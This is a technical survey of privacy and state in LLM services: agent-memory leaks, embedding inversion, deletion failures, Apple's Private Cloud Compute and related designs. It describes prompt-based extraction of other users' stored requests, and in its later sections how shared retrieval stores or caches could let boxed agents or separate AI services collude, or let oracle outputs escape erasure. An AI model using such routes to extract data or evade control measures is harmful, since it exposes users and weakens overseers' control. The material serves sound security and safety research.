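A filter works only if every route to the data applies it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service that was supposed to separate groups of agents, called fleets, within one customer's account. About 44% of searches for an entry from the wrong fleet returned it. An agent that had an entry's ID could also read the entry directly, because the service checked only the agent's customer account, not its fleet. A fix on 31 May 2026 closed the direct route, and in a new test the service refused all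 36 forbidden reads and allowed all 36 permitted ones.

### Asking an agent for other people's requests

In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much an ordinary user could extract from a store that did not filter records by owner. They used two agents built on GPT-4o. One, EHRAgent, answers clinicians' questions about patient records by writing and running code, and the other shops on a simulated website. Both agents save past requests with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the next task. The researchers filled each store with 200 records based on existing research datasets.

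The attacker could only send requests. Asking an agent to repeat its whole prompt works badly because the prompt contains long instructions and tool descriptions as well as the earlier example requests. A shopping agent also searches and clicks instead of writing replies. Each attack prompt therefore had two parts. The first asked only for the example requests, and the second told the agent to output them in a way that suited its job, such as by entering them in the shop's search box.

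Thirty of these prompts, all written by GPT-4, recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from EHRAgent and 26 from the shopping agent. Without the second part of the prompt, the attack recovered only six requests from the shopping agent. More than 80% of the full prompts returned every request that the search had retrieved.

The main limit on the attack was the search, because similar prompts find the same records. EHRAgent retrieves four records at a time, so 30 prompts could have retrieved 120 different records, but they retrieved only 55. An attacker who knows how the search works can reduce this overlap. Adding a different product term, such as "furniture", to each of 50 prompts to the shopping agent raised the number of different records retrieved from 35 to 84, though the attack did not extract all of them.

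How much an attacker can recover also depends on the store's design and size. EHRAgent compares requests by edit distance, which counts changes in spelling. When Wang and colleagues switched it to cosine similarity, the number of recovered requests fell from 50 to between 20 and 27 for the two embedding models with complete results. With edit distance, the attack recovered 31 requests from a store of 50 and 59 from a store of 500, so the larger store leaked more requests but a smaller share of its contents. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger stores are riskier therefore applies only to the number of leaked records.

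Retrieving more text per request helps attackers as well as users. Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in old conversations, then tried to get the agent to reveal them. With Google's Gemma 3 12B and a store of the users' own words, retrieving six pieces instead of one raised the share of correct answers about the user from 46% to 66% and the share of codes recovered from 47% to about 90%.

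Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate memories for each user would limit their attack. Their results show the risk of leaving out the owner filter, but provide little evidence about stores that have one. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) found that even when memories are separated, private ones can leak through the external tools that an agent uses.

### Recovering text from embeddings

A company can send only the embeddings of its documents to a hosted vector database, which returns the best match without receiving the text. This protects the documents only if nobody can turn the embeddings back into text.

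Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker often can. Let $\phi$ be the embedding model and $e$ a stolen vector. The attacker looks for the text whose embedding is closest to $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e).$$

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so Morris and colleagues trained one model to guess a text from its vector and another to correct the guess. The second model receives the current guess, its embedding, and the difference between that embedding and the stolen vector. It then rewrites the guess to bring the two vectors closer, and the process repeats. The attacker must be able to embed texts of their choice, which anyone can do with a commercial embedding API.

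Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used the same method on newer embedding models, including text-embedding-3-small, the OpenAI model whose cache all customers shared at the time of the Stanford audit. The table shows how often each attack recovered the whole text:

| Study | Embedding model | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens | 92.0% |
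| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Clinical notes cut to 32 tokens | 26.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages of about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages of about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health prompts of 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General prompts of 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
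| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral's mistral-embed | Health prompts of 60–80 characters | 31.6% |

The lower figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because the two studies ran the attack differently. Morris and colleagues ran up to 50 rounds of correction and followed several candidate texts at once, while Elaasar and Lopes ran at most five rounds with one candidate. The studies also used different texts. None of the health prompts came from patient records, and many may follow familiar patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which are easier to guess. The study that used them had no control to measure how often the attack would succeed without the right vector.

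An inexact reconstruction can still reveal important details. Morris and colleagues recovered only about a quarter of the clinical notes exactly, but they recovered 89% of the full names. The names were invented to replace the patients' real ones. Some came back slightly wrong, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Langerak and colleagues repeated the original experiments with the published attack models and confirmed the main results. They also recovered some passwords from their embeddings, so the method isn't limited to ordinary sentences. The method's main weakness is that recovery gets much worse as the text gets longer, while the vector stays the same size. A memory feature that saves short facts about people therefore produces the kind of embedding that is easiest to turn back into text.

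Training the attack for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text (2026), which needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. The attacker only needs to be able to query the embedding model.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes even that requirement by translating vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one. The method learns from a large collection of vectors from each model, with no texts in common. The translated vectors can reveal what a document, such as an e-mail, is about, but the translation isn't always reliable. On patient records, the translated vector was closest to the correct one every time for some pairs of models and only 1% of the time for another pair.

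Small changes to the vectors can make it much harder to recover the original text. Morris and colleagues found that one level of random noise reduced search quality by about 2%, while a score for how closely the reconstruction matched the original fell to 13% of its previous value. Seputis and colleagues found that storing each number in the vectors with only 8 bits also reduced recovery while preserving search quality. But these tests used attack models trained on unchanged vectors. An attacker who knows about the change could train on vectors altered in the same way and might recover more.

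An ordinary memory feature usually stores the text next to its vector, so a thief can read the text without inverting the vector. Inversion matters more when a company shares only vectors, or when a service deletes a text but fails to delete its vector.

### When colleagues share one memory

A team may share an agent's memory on purpose, so that what the agent works out for one person can help the next. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this sharing can produce wrong answers when everybody acts in good faith. In one example, a user asks a hospital agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. Another user later asks for a count of last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, and gets one based on the first user's definition.

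The researchers wrote 34 source interactions, each with a convention that made sense for the person who introduced it. They paired each interaction with up to three related tasks from other users for which the convention was wrong. They used only tasks that the agent solved correctly without the earlier interaction, and ran every pair three times. The agents used GPT-4o and worked with two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace.

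| Setting | Answers changed by the stored interaction | After cleaning the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 59.6% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57.4% | 6% |

These percentages show that an agent often applies a stored convention without checking whether it fits the new user. In the Slack test, one user accepted that #general was only for official announcements. When another user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, the agent posted it in #random. The percentages don't measure how often the problem occurs at work, because the researchers chose conventions and tasks that were likely to clash.

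To clean the memory, a language model rewrote each interaction before storage and removed personal preferences and local rules. This worked well for chat messages, but the hospital agent's memory also contained program code, which the cleaning did not fully change. For example, the description of a solution might no longer mention rounding while the stored code still rounded the numbers. The agent then copied the code for the next user. In the eICU tests without cleaning, almost all the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have little reason to question.

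An owner filter would prevent this, but it would also stop colleagues from benefiting from each other's work. Yang and colleagues suggest storing a record of who created each entry, for which task and within what limits, and checking that record before the agent reuses the entry for someone else. An attacker could also plant a misleading convention, much as in a semantic cache.

### Why deletion is easier than in the weights

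Memory in a database is easier to inspect and change than memory in the weights. An operator can list everything stored under Alice's name, let her correct it, and delete a single row. Training spreads a document's influence over billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model has learned, so there is no row to delete. Lin recommends explicit memory layers that people can audit, with their own access controls. Readable text with an owner label fits this recommendation well, but embeddings fit it less well because a person can't tell by looking at a vector what it represents or whether it still describes a deleted note.

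*MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a different study from the one by Mudgal and colleagues, describes Mem0, a memory system in production use that uses a vector database, a graph database and a key-value store. To remove a fact, Mem0 searches for entries with a similar meaning and deletes their text and embeddings. It keeps images and information it has derived from the deleted text.

Wang and Zhang tested several systems with 1,053 direct questions about deleted facts concerning 113 invented people. Mem0, which actually deletes the fact, revealed it in 0.9% of cases, compared with 17.0% for a system that kept everything in the prompt and only suppressed the fact in the model's replies.

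*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) reported much less favourable results. In its benchmark, even the best combination of model and memory system handled only 1.5% of requests to forget correctly from start to finish. With two of the three models, Mem0 and two similar systems scored above 87% for retaining information but below 25% for forgetting it as required.

The two results are compatible if the difficulty lies in the steps before deletion. When a user writes "forget what I told you about my sister", the system has to recognise the request and find every entry it covers, without removing the wrong ones. A list of saved memories with a delete button avoids most of this work because the user chooses the entry.

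### Copies in summaries, indexes, backups and caches

Even when the service deletes the right entry, the same information may exist elsewhere. Wang and Zhang define the completeness of forgetting a fact $f$ as

$$FC(f) = \frac{\text{copies and derived forms of } f \text{ that the system deletes}}{\text{all copies and derived forms of } f}.$$

Suppose a service stores Alice's message about a diagnosis, the message's embedding, a summary that mentions the diagnosis, and the summary's embedding. If it deletes the message and its embedding, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. But anyone who can read the summary still learns the diagnosis, so Alice gets much less than half the protection she would get if the service deleted all four items.

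Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured this with their random codes. When Gemma's memory held summaries of key facts, they could recover the code from the summaries in 21% of cases, both before and after deleting only the original message. With GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 20% before and 22% after, a difference well within chance. Recovery fell to zero when they rewrote the summary from the cleaned conversation, deleted the summary, or replaced the code with a redaction mark. The deletion tests used only 50 conversations, but the result is easy to explain, since a summary is a separate text and deleting its source doesn't change it.

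Summaries also provide some protection before anyone asks for deletion. Storing only key facts reduced the share of codes recovered from Gemma's memory from 73% to 29%, averaged over different amounts of retrieved text, while correct answers about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. But a summary of personal facts tends to leave out random codes and keep information such as a diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that people usually want to delete meaningful facts, which their test could not measure.

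The test also could not detect everything an old embedding might reveal, because the researchers questioned the agent, which receives only text. The simplest deletion method removed the code from the original text but did not recompute the embedding, so someone with a copy of the database could try to invert the old embedding. The password experiment suggests this would sometimes work even for text without much meaning.

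For text, keeping track of copies is mostly an engineering problem. The service can record which messages went into each summary and rebuild the summary when a user deletes one of them. A fact that can be inferred from other things the user has kept is harder to remove. In one of Wang and Zhang's examples, a user deletes a preference for diving in warm tropical water. The remaining pictures, attached to other facts, show a diving watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast, and a model that can read images infers the preference from them.

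In Wang and Zhang's tests, other stored texts revealed 18.3% of deleted facts. Images attached to other facts revealed 12.0%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers used somebody else's images. They count all of this as failed deletion, which is a strict standard because the user never asked the service to remove the other material. A broader deletion that also removed images related to the fact reduced the 12.0% to 2.0%, but it removed 21% of the images the user had kept. A user might accept that loss to hide a pregnancy from an employer, but probably not to correct an old holiday preference.

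Other copies exist for technical reasons. Some vector indexes first mark an entry as deleted and remove its data later. A backup contains the row until the operator overwrites that backup, and restoring it also restores the memory unless the operator repeats every later deletion. If the service recently added the memory to a prompt, its keys and values may remain in the prefix cache, at some providers for up to 24 hours. A semantic cache may also hold an answer that the model wrote with the memory in its prompt.

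An owner label on the original row doesn't automatically carry over to any of these copies, so the operator has to link each one to the source or give it an expiry date. If a provider has already trained a model on the conversation, neither measure removes the fact from the weights.

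## Systems designed to keep nothing between requests

Deleting a fact is difficult once a service has copied it into summaries, indexes and caches, but a service that never keeps the fact doesn't have to delete it. Apple designed its cloud AI around this principle in 2024, and some proposals for controlling very capable AI systems rely on a similar separation between tasks.

### How Apple's servers erase a request

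Apple's phones and computers run small AI models themselves and send harder tasks to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a fleet of servers with their own operating system. The device decides in the background which tasks to send. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that even summarising an e-mail uses PCC, and that users cannot restrict the AI features to their own device.

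*Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced Apple's system of that name, lists "stateless computation on personal user data" as the first requirement. The servers may use the data only to answer the request. Nobody but the user may see it, not even Apple's staff, and the servers may not keep any of it after responding, including in logs.

Apple's rule differs from the definition of "stateless" at the start, which covers only what can affect a later response. A log of personal data that no program reads would break Apple's rule without changing any response. The rule would allow a cache of Apple's own fixed instructions, which contain no personal data, even if the cache made some replies faster.

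A PCC server, or node, erases data at three points:

1. When a request finishes, the program that ran the model deletes the request's data.
2. From time to time, the node replaces the address spaces (the areas of memory that belong to a program) in which it handles user data. This limits the harm if the first step missed something.
3. When the node restarts, its security processor creates new random encryption keys for the disk and does not keep the old ones. Whatever was on the disk becomes unreadable.

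The first step depends on ordinary software working correctly. Restarting after every request would be safer but far too slow, because loading a model with 70 billion two-byte weights (140 GB) at 5 GB/s would take 28 seconds. The node therefore has to keep running and delete exactly the right data. Dittmar and colleagues point out that cryptography alone can't force a server to delete a request it has decrypted.

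PCC nodes also have no remote shell that would let an engineer inspect a running server. They have no general-purpose logging either, and only a fixed set of approved logs and measurements can leave a node.

The user's phone still has the e-mails, messages and notes that make an assistant useful, and sends the relevant ones with each request. Under the opening definition, this context is part of the request $x$, not the service's state $s$.

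Some state remains outside the nodes. Apple limits how much each device can use PCC, although the servers are not supposed to be able to identify who sent a request. A device therefore gets a long-lived token and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens, using a type of signature that lets Apple check that a token is valid without linking it to a person. Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, and that heavy use could disable it for one to two months. Earlier requests can affect whether a later one gets an answer, so PCC as a whole isn't strictly stateless.

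The gateway also has to keep a list of the one-time tokens it has already accepted, so that it can refuse them if they are sent again. In the researchers' tests, the same token worked two to five times before the gateway refused it. Apple acknowledged this and other flaws in the handling of tokens, but only clarified its documentation.

### What outsiders can verify

Most companies ask customers to trust their retention policies. Apple lets outsiders check part of its promise:

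1. Apple enters a fingerprint of every PCC software release in a public log, from which nobody can remove it unnoticed.
2. Each node sends the user's device an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running.
3. The device compares the attestation with the log and encrypts the request so that only nodes with a matching release can read it.
4. Researchers download the software, compare its fingerprint with the log and look for faults.

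Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment that runs the node software on a Mac. Researchers can send it requests and watch what happens to the data.

Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so devices may use software that outsiders cannot yet examine. It publishes source code only for selected parts. Dittmar and colleagues add that researchers can't rebuild the programs from source to confirm that they match the published code.

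An attestation shows which program a server is running, but not whether that program has bugs. The source code of SGLang, the engine behind the Cloudflare leak, was public, and an attestation would only have confirmed that the servers were running the faulty version. Apple (2026) also publishes an assurance report by the accountants Ernst & Young, but the report covers the system that sets up PCC nodes, not how those nodes process requests.

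Dittmar and colleagues also tested PCC from the outside. They wrote a chat program that sent each question without the earlier conversation, so a reply that referred to that conversation would have suggested that the server had stored it. They also repeated some benchmark questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same results. They concluded that PCC's responses are "state independent".

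This is some evidence against a memory that changes the text of replies. But the researchers did not compare response times for new and repeated prompts, so they would not have noticed a prefix cache.

Even a perfectly stateless node accounts for only part of how a service handles a user's data. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that Apple's claim of statelessness can hold when PCC runs a model, but not if Apple trains on the data, because training retains it. Apple's post describes only running models.

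Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) raises a separate problem, which is that an agent planning a dinner might send the guests' allergies to a search engine, which can keep them even if the PCC node erases its own copy. A reader replied that Apple's agents have no access to the public internet, but gave no source.

### Prefix caching inside Private Cloud Compute

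Apple's announcements of PCC in 2024 and of its expansion in 2026 do not mention a KV cache or prefix caching. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured the contents list of Apple's PCC security guide on 7 July. In its copy, one page is called "Stateless Inference" and covers the engine that runs the models. Another covers a "Multi-Turn Agent", which handles conversations and tool use over a persistent connection "with bounded cross-request state". At least one PCC application therefore carries something over from one request to the next. The list doesn't show what that is, how Apple limits it, or whether it includes keys and values.

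A node has to hold a KV cache while it writes a reply, but keeping a user's keys and values for a later request would conflict with Apple's promise to retain no user data "in any form" after the response.

Such a cache would also be of little use. PCC hides the sender's identity from the load balancer so that an attacker can't steer a particular person's requests to a compromised node. Without that identity, the load balancer also can't send a returning user back to the node that holds their cache. Cloudflare and Moonshot AI rely on routing users back this way for their high hit rates.

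A persistent connection could solve the problem by keeping a conversation in one place. Apple could also cache a task's fixed instructions, such as those for summarising, without storing personal data. Both are inferences from the design, and the announcements don't confirm either.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements stay the same, but the new nodes use Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors instead of Apple's own chips. The nodes run in trusted execution environments, which Google Cloud says keep data encrypted and isolated even while a program is using it. Apple still decides which software its devices trust.

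The new nodes run "shared inference software" that restarts after "a short time-to-live". This suggests that one process serves several users between restarts, so a deletion error could pass one user's data to another until the next restart. Apple does not say how long the time-to-live is. It said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Converge Digest's report on a talk by Apple's head of security engineering, lists "encrypted user state management" alongside stateless inference, which also suggests that PCC now handles some state.

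### Two other private services

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features on users' devices, and InfoQ's *Private AI Compute Enables Google Inference with Hardware Isolation* (2025) describes its design as ephemeral, meaning it keeps data only briefly. Such a promise needs outside checks. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system on standard cloud hardware, points out that a provider that controls both the hardware and the software can normally read all the data in plaintext. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an overview of the field, reports that there is little public information on how Apple and Google protect data on their own chips.

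Tinfoil, a small company that runs open models in trusted execution environments, chose to keep a prefix cache and protect it. In *Architecting secure prompt caching*, Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026) point out that separate caches for each account don't protect customers from the provider. Tinfoil can't read a customer's prompts, but it knows her API key because it has to bill her. If the key alone determined her part of the cache, Tinfoil could submit guesses at her prompts in her name and time the replies.

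Tinfoil's software therefore creates a secret on Alice's computer and encrypts it so that only the protected server can read it. The server calculates the cache salt from this secret and her account. Tinfoil can still send requests under Alice's account, but without the secret those requests cannot match her cache entries. Customers who use other software and supply no secret get a salt based on their API key, which protects them from other customers but not from Tinfoil.

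The cache stays in GPU memory and disappears when the server shuts down, but it has no fixed expiry time. Tinfoil considered using a new secret for every session, but then a programmer's second session could not have reused the project instructions cached in the first.

Storing the cache on disk would be harder. Tinfoil explains that one protected server can encrypt its own cache with a key that only it holds, but several servers reading the same disk would need a safe way to share a key.

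### Safety designs that rely on separate episodes

Some AI safety researchers want to separate tasks for another reason. They worry that a very capable system could pursue its own aims across many tasks, for example by manipulating people a little at a time or coordinating with other systems.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that society can get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services instead of one agent with lasting goals. Each service performs a limited task with limited resources and time, then delivers its result. A translation service, for example, is finished once it has delivered the translation. Drexler also argues that developers can use such systems to check each other if they avoid conditions that make collusion easy. Collusion is harder when the systems have different knowledge and tasks and few ways to communicate.

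Drexler's services perform separate tasks, but they don't have to forget everything. He expects developers to collect experience from many copies of a system and use it to train the next version, because this works better than letting each copy learn alone. The experience persists in the new version, which people can test before releasing it.

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses resetting an oracle between questions so that it can't use what it learned about the people asking in earlier exchanges. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two designs that also limit what an oracle can gain from its answer.

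The first is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, a random event $E$ causes the system to erase the answer before anybody reads it, and only then does the oracle receive a reward:

$$R = \mathbf{1}_E \cdot s(a, z).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $s(a, z)$ measures how well the answer $a$ matches the actual outcome $z$. Suppose an oracle is asked to forecast next year's oil price. Publishing the forecast could move the price, so the oracle might earn a reward by making its own forecast come true. Under this rule, it earns nothing from an answer that people read, so it has no reason to manipulate them. The score from an erased run can persist, because the oracle needs it to learn.

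The second is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose its answers from a short list. With 1,024 possible answers, each one conveys at most 10 bits, too few for a detailed plan. But a hundred answers could convey 1,000 bits, so the design also treats each question as a separate episode whose reward doesn't depend on anything that happens later. This gives the oracle no incentive to spread a message over many answers.

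Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine short episodes with a physical barrier. Their boxed myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends. The agent chooses its actions to maximise only the expected reward for the current episode of $m$ steps,

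$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m \mid \text{everything observed so far} \right].$$

The agent may influence the outside world through what the operator does after leaving, but by then it can no longer gain reward from that episode, so power outside the room is useless to it. The proof that the agent eventually behaves this way depends on several assumptions, including one about how much memory it takes to model the outside world.

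This agent keeps its full history and updates its beliefs from one episode to the next, since otherwise it could not learn. Only the period over which it counts rewards restarts with each episode.

### Whether these arguments survive a server that keeps state

The argument for the boxed agent does not depend on forgetting, so a private cache on the computer in the room would do no harm. A store shared with the outside world would be a serious problem. Suppose other agents can search the retrieval store that holds the boxed agent's notes. One of them could read a request there, act on it and save a reply, which the boxed agent could retrieve before the episode ends. Information would have left the room and returned while the door was shut, so power over the outside world could earn the agent a reward.

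A shared retrieval store also weakens Drexler's argument against collusion, because it lets separate services leave messages for each other. One service could mark a document as safe and leave a note asking the next reviewer to agree. The store removes one obstacle to collusion, though it does not give the services a reason to collude.

The counterfactual oracle requires the server to erase every copy of the answer. A semantic cache could return the supposedly erased answer to the next person who asks a similar question. A prefix cache that stores blocks of the reply would let someone test guesses about it. The oracle could then influence people even in the cases that determine its reward.

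A prefix cache threatens these designs much less than a store that returns text does. It mainly changes the response time, which a model normally can't observe because it isn't in the prompt. An agent could observe it with a tool that sends prompts and times the responses. The cache can also slightly change the computed values through rounding.

### How much a store can reveal

Information theory can put a number on this difference. The bound below is this text's own calculation, not a published result. Let $U$ be everything that past users sent, $S$ the contents of the store, and $Y$ the response to a fixed request, including its delay. If $Y$ depends on $U$ only through $S$, then

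$$I(U; Y) \le I(U; S) \le H(S).$$

$I(U; Y)$ is the average number of bits the response reveals about past users. $H(S)$ is the entropy of the store, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its contents. The first inequality holds because processing $S$ cannot add information about $U$, a standard result called the data-processing inequality.

For a prefix cache, $H(S)$ is enormous, but most of the contents can't affect any one response. In an ideal cache that requires exact matches, the store acts only through the length of the hit, $L$, so the response reveals at most $H(L)$ bits. A prompt of 5,000 tokens contains 312 full blocks of 16 tokens. The hit can cover anything from none of them to all 312, which makes 313 possible outcomes:

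$$H(L) \le \log_2 313 \approx 8.3 \text{ bits}.$$

A retrieval store returns text. Five passages of 500 tokens contain 2,500 tokens, and each could be any of about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary:

$$2{,}500 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 42{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

This is about 5,000 times as much. Real text is more predictable, so the true amount is smaller. At about four characters per token and one bit per character (a common rough estimate for English), the passages would contain about 10,000 bits. The reply's length also limits the amount, since 300 tokens can convey at most about 5,100 bits.

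These limits rest on several assumptions:

- The weights and the fresh randomness do not depend on past users.
- The request contains nothing that came from past users, although in practice outputs fed back as inputs can also carry information from one request to another.
- Cached keys and values are exactly those that the server would recompute.
- The delay does not reveal where the server stored the data. If each hit could consist of one stretch from GPU memory, then one from ordinary memory and one from an SSD, there would be about 5.2 million combinations, and the limit would rise to 22.3 bits.
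- The server reads only data that belongs to the request. The uncleared pages in the Cloudflare leak broke this assumption.

The 8.3-bit limit is per request, so an attacker who sends $n$ requests of this length can learn up to $8.3n$ bits and may be able to reconstruct a prompt piece by piece. Most requests reveal much less. If a document has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the cache, testing for it gives about 0.01 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no.

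The bound limits the amount of information but not its importance, so a single yes-or-no answer can still do harm, as in the law firm example.

### Resetting a service, store by store

A full reset has to cover every part of the service that can influence a later response.

| What persists | What a reset requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Never train on requests, or restore the original weights | The model can't learn from use |
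| Prefix cache | Drop all blocks, including copies on other machines and SSDs | The server repeats prefill |
| GPU memory pages | Wait for unfinished transfers, then overwrite the pages | Some extra memory traffic and waiting |
| Semantic cache | Delete the answers and their embeddings | Every question goes to the model |
| Tool-result cache | Delete the results and discard half-finished connections | The agent repeats searches and downloads |
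| Retrieval store | Delete texts, vectors, summaries and backups, or let users keep the data themselves | The service forgets its users, or prompts get longer |
| Usage limits and misuse records | Delete them | Abuse becomes harder to stop |

The cost depends heavily on how often the operator resets. Suppose an agent works through $N$ steps, each of which adds $a$ tokens to the conversation. With a prefix cache, the server processes each token once, or $aN$ in total. If it resets after every step, it has to process the whole conversation again each time:

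$$a + 2a + \dots + Na = \frac{aN(N+1)}{2}.$$

If a task has 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, a system that keeps nothing between requests processes 2.55 million tokens instead of 100,000, or 25.5 times as many. The extra computation is larger still, because attention takes more work per token in longer prompts.

Clearing the cache at the end of each session, instead of after each request, avoids most of this repeated computation. Programming agents would lose few cache hits, since nearly all of theirs come from within the same session. A service that answers many users' questions about the same documents would lose many more. The operator also has to keep each session's cache in memory between messages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes about 13 GB. If the operator drops it to free that space, the next message needs a full prefill.

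Old information can also pass from one store to another during a reset. If the operator clears the semantic cache while a request is still running, the system may then save an answer containing old information to the emptied cache. A safer procedure is to stop accepting requests, let the running ones and their memory transfers finish, and clear all the stores before reopening the service.

The operator should test whether the reset worked, since llama.cpp's erase command reported success while leaving the data in place. Before the reset, a tester can send a long random text and save a random code word as a memory. Afterwards, the tester sends the text again, checks the response time and the number of cached tokens, and asks for the code word. On a service with many servers, the tester has to repeat this often enough to reach each one, because any server missed may still hold a copy.
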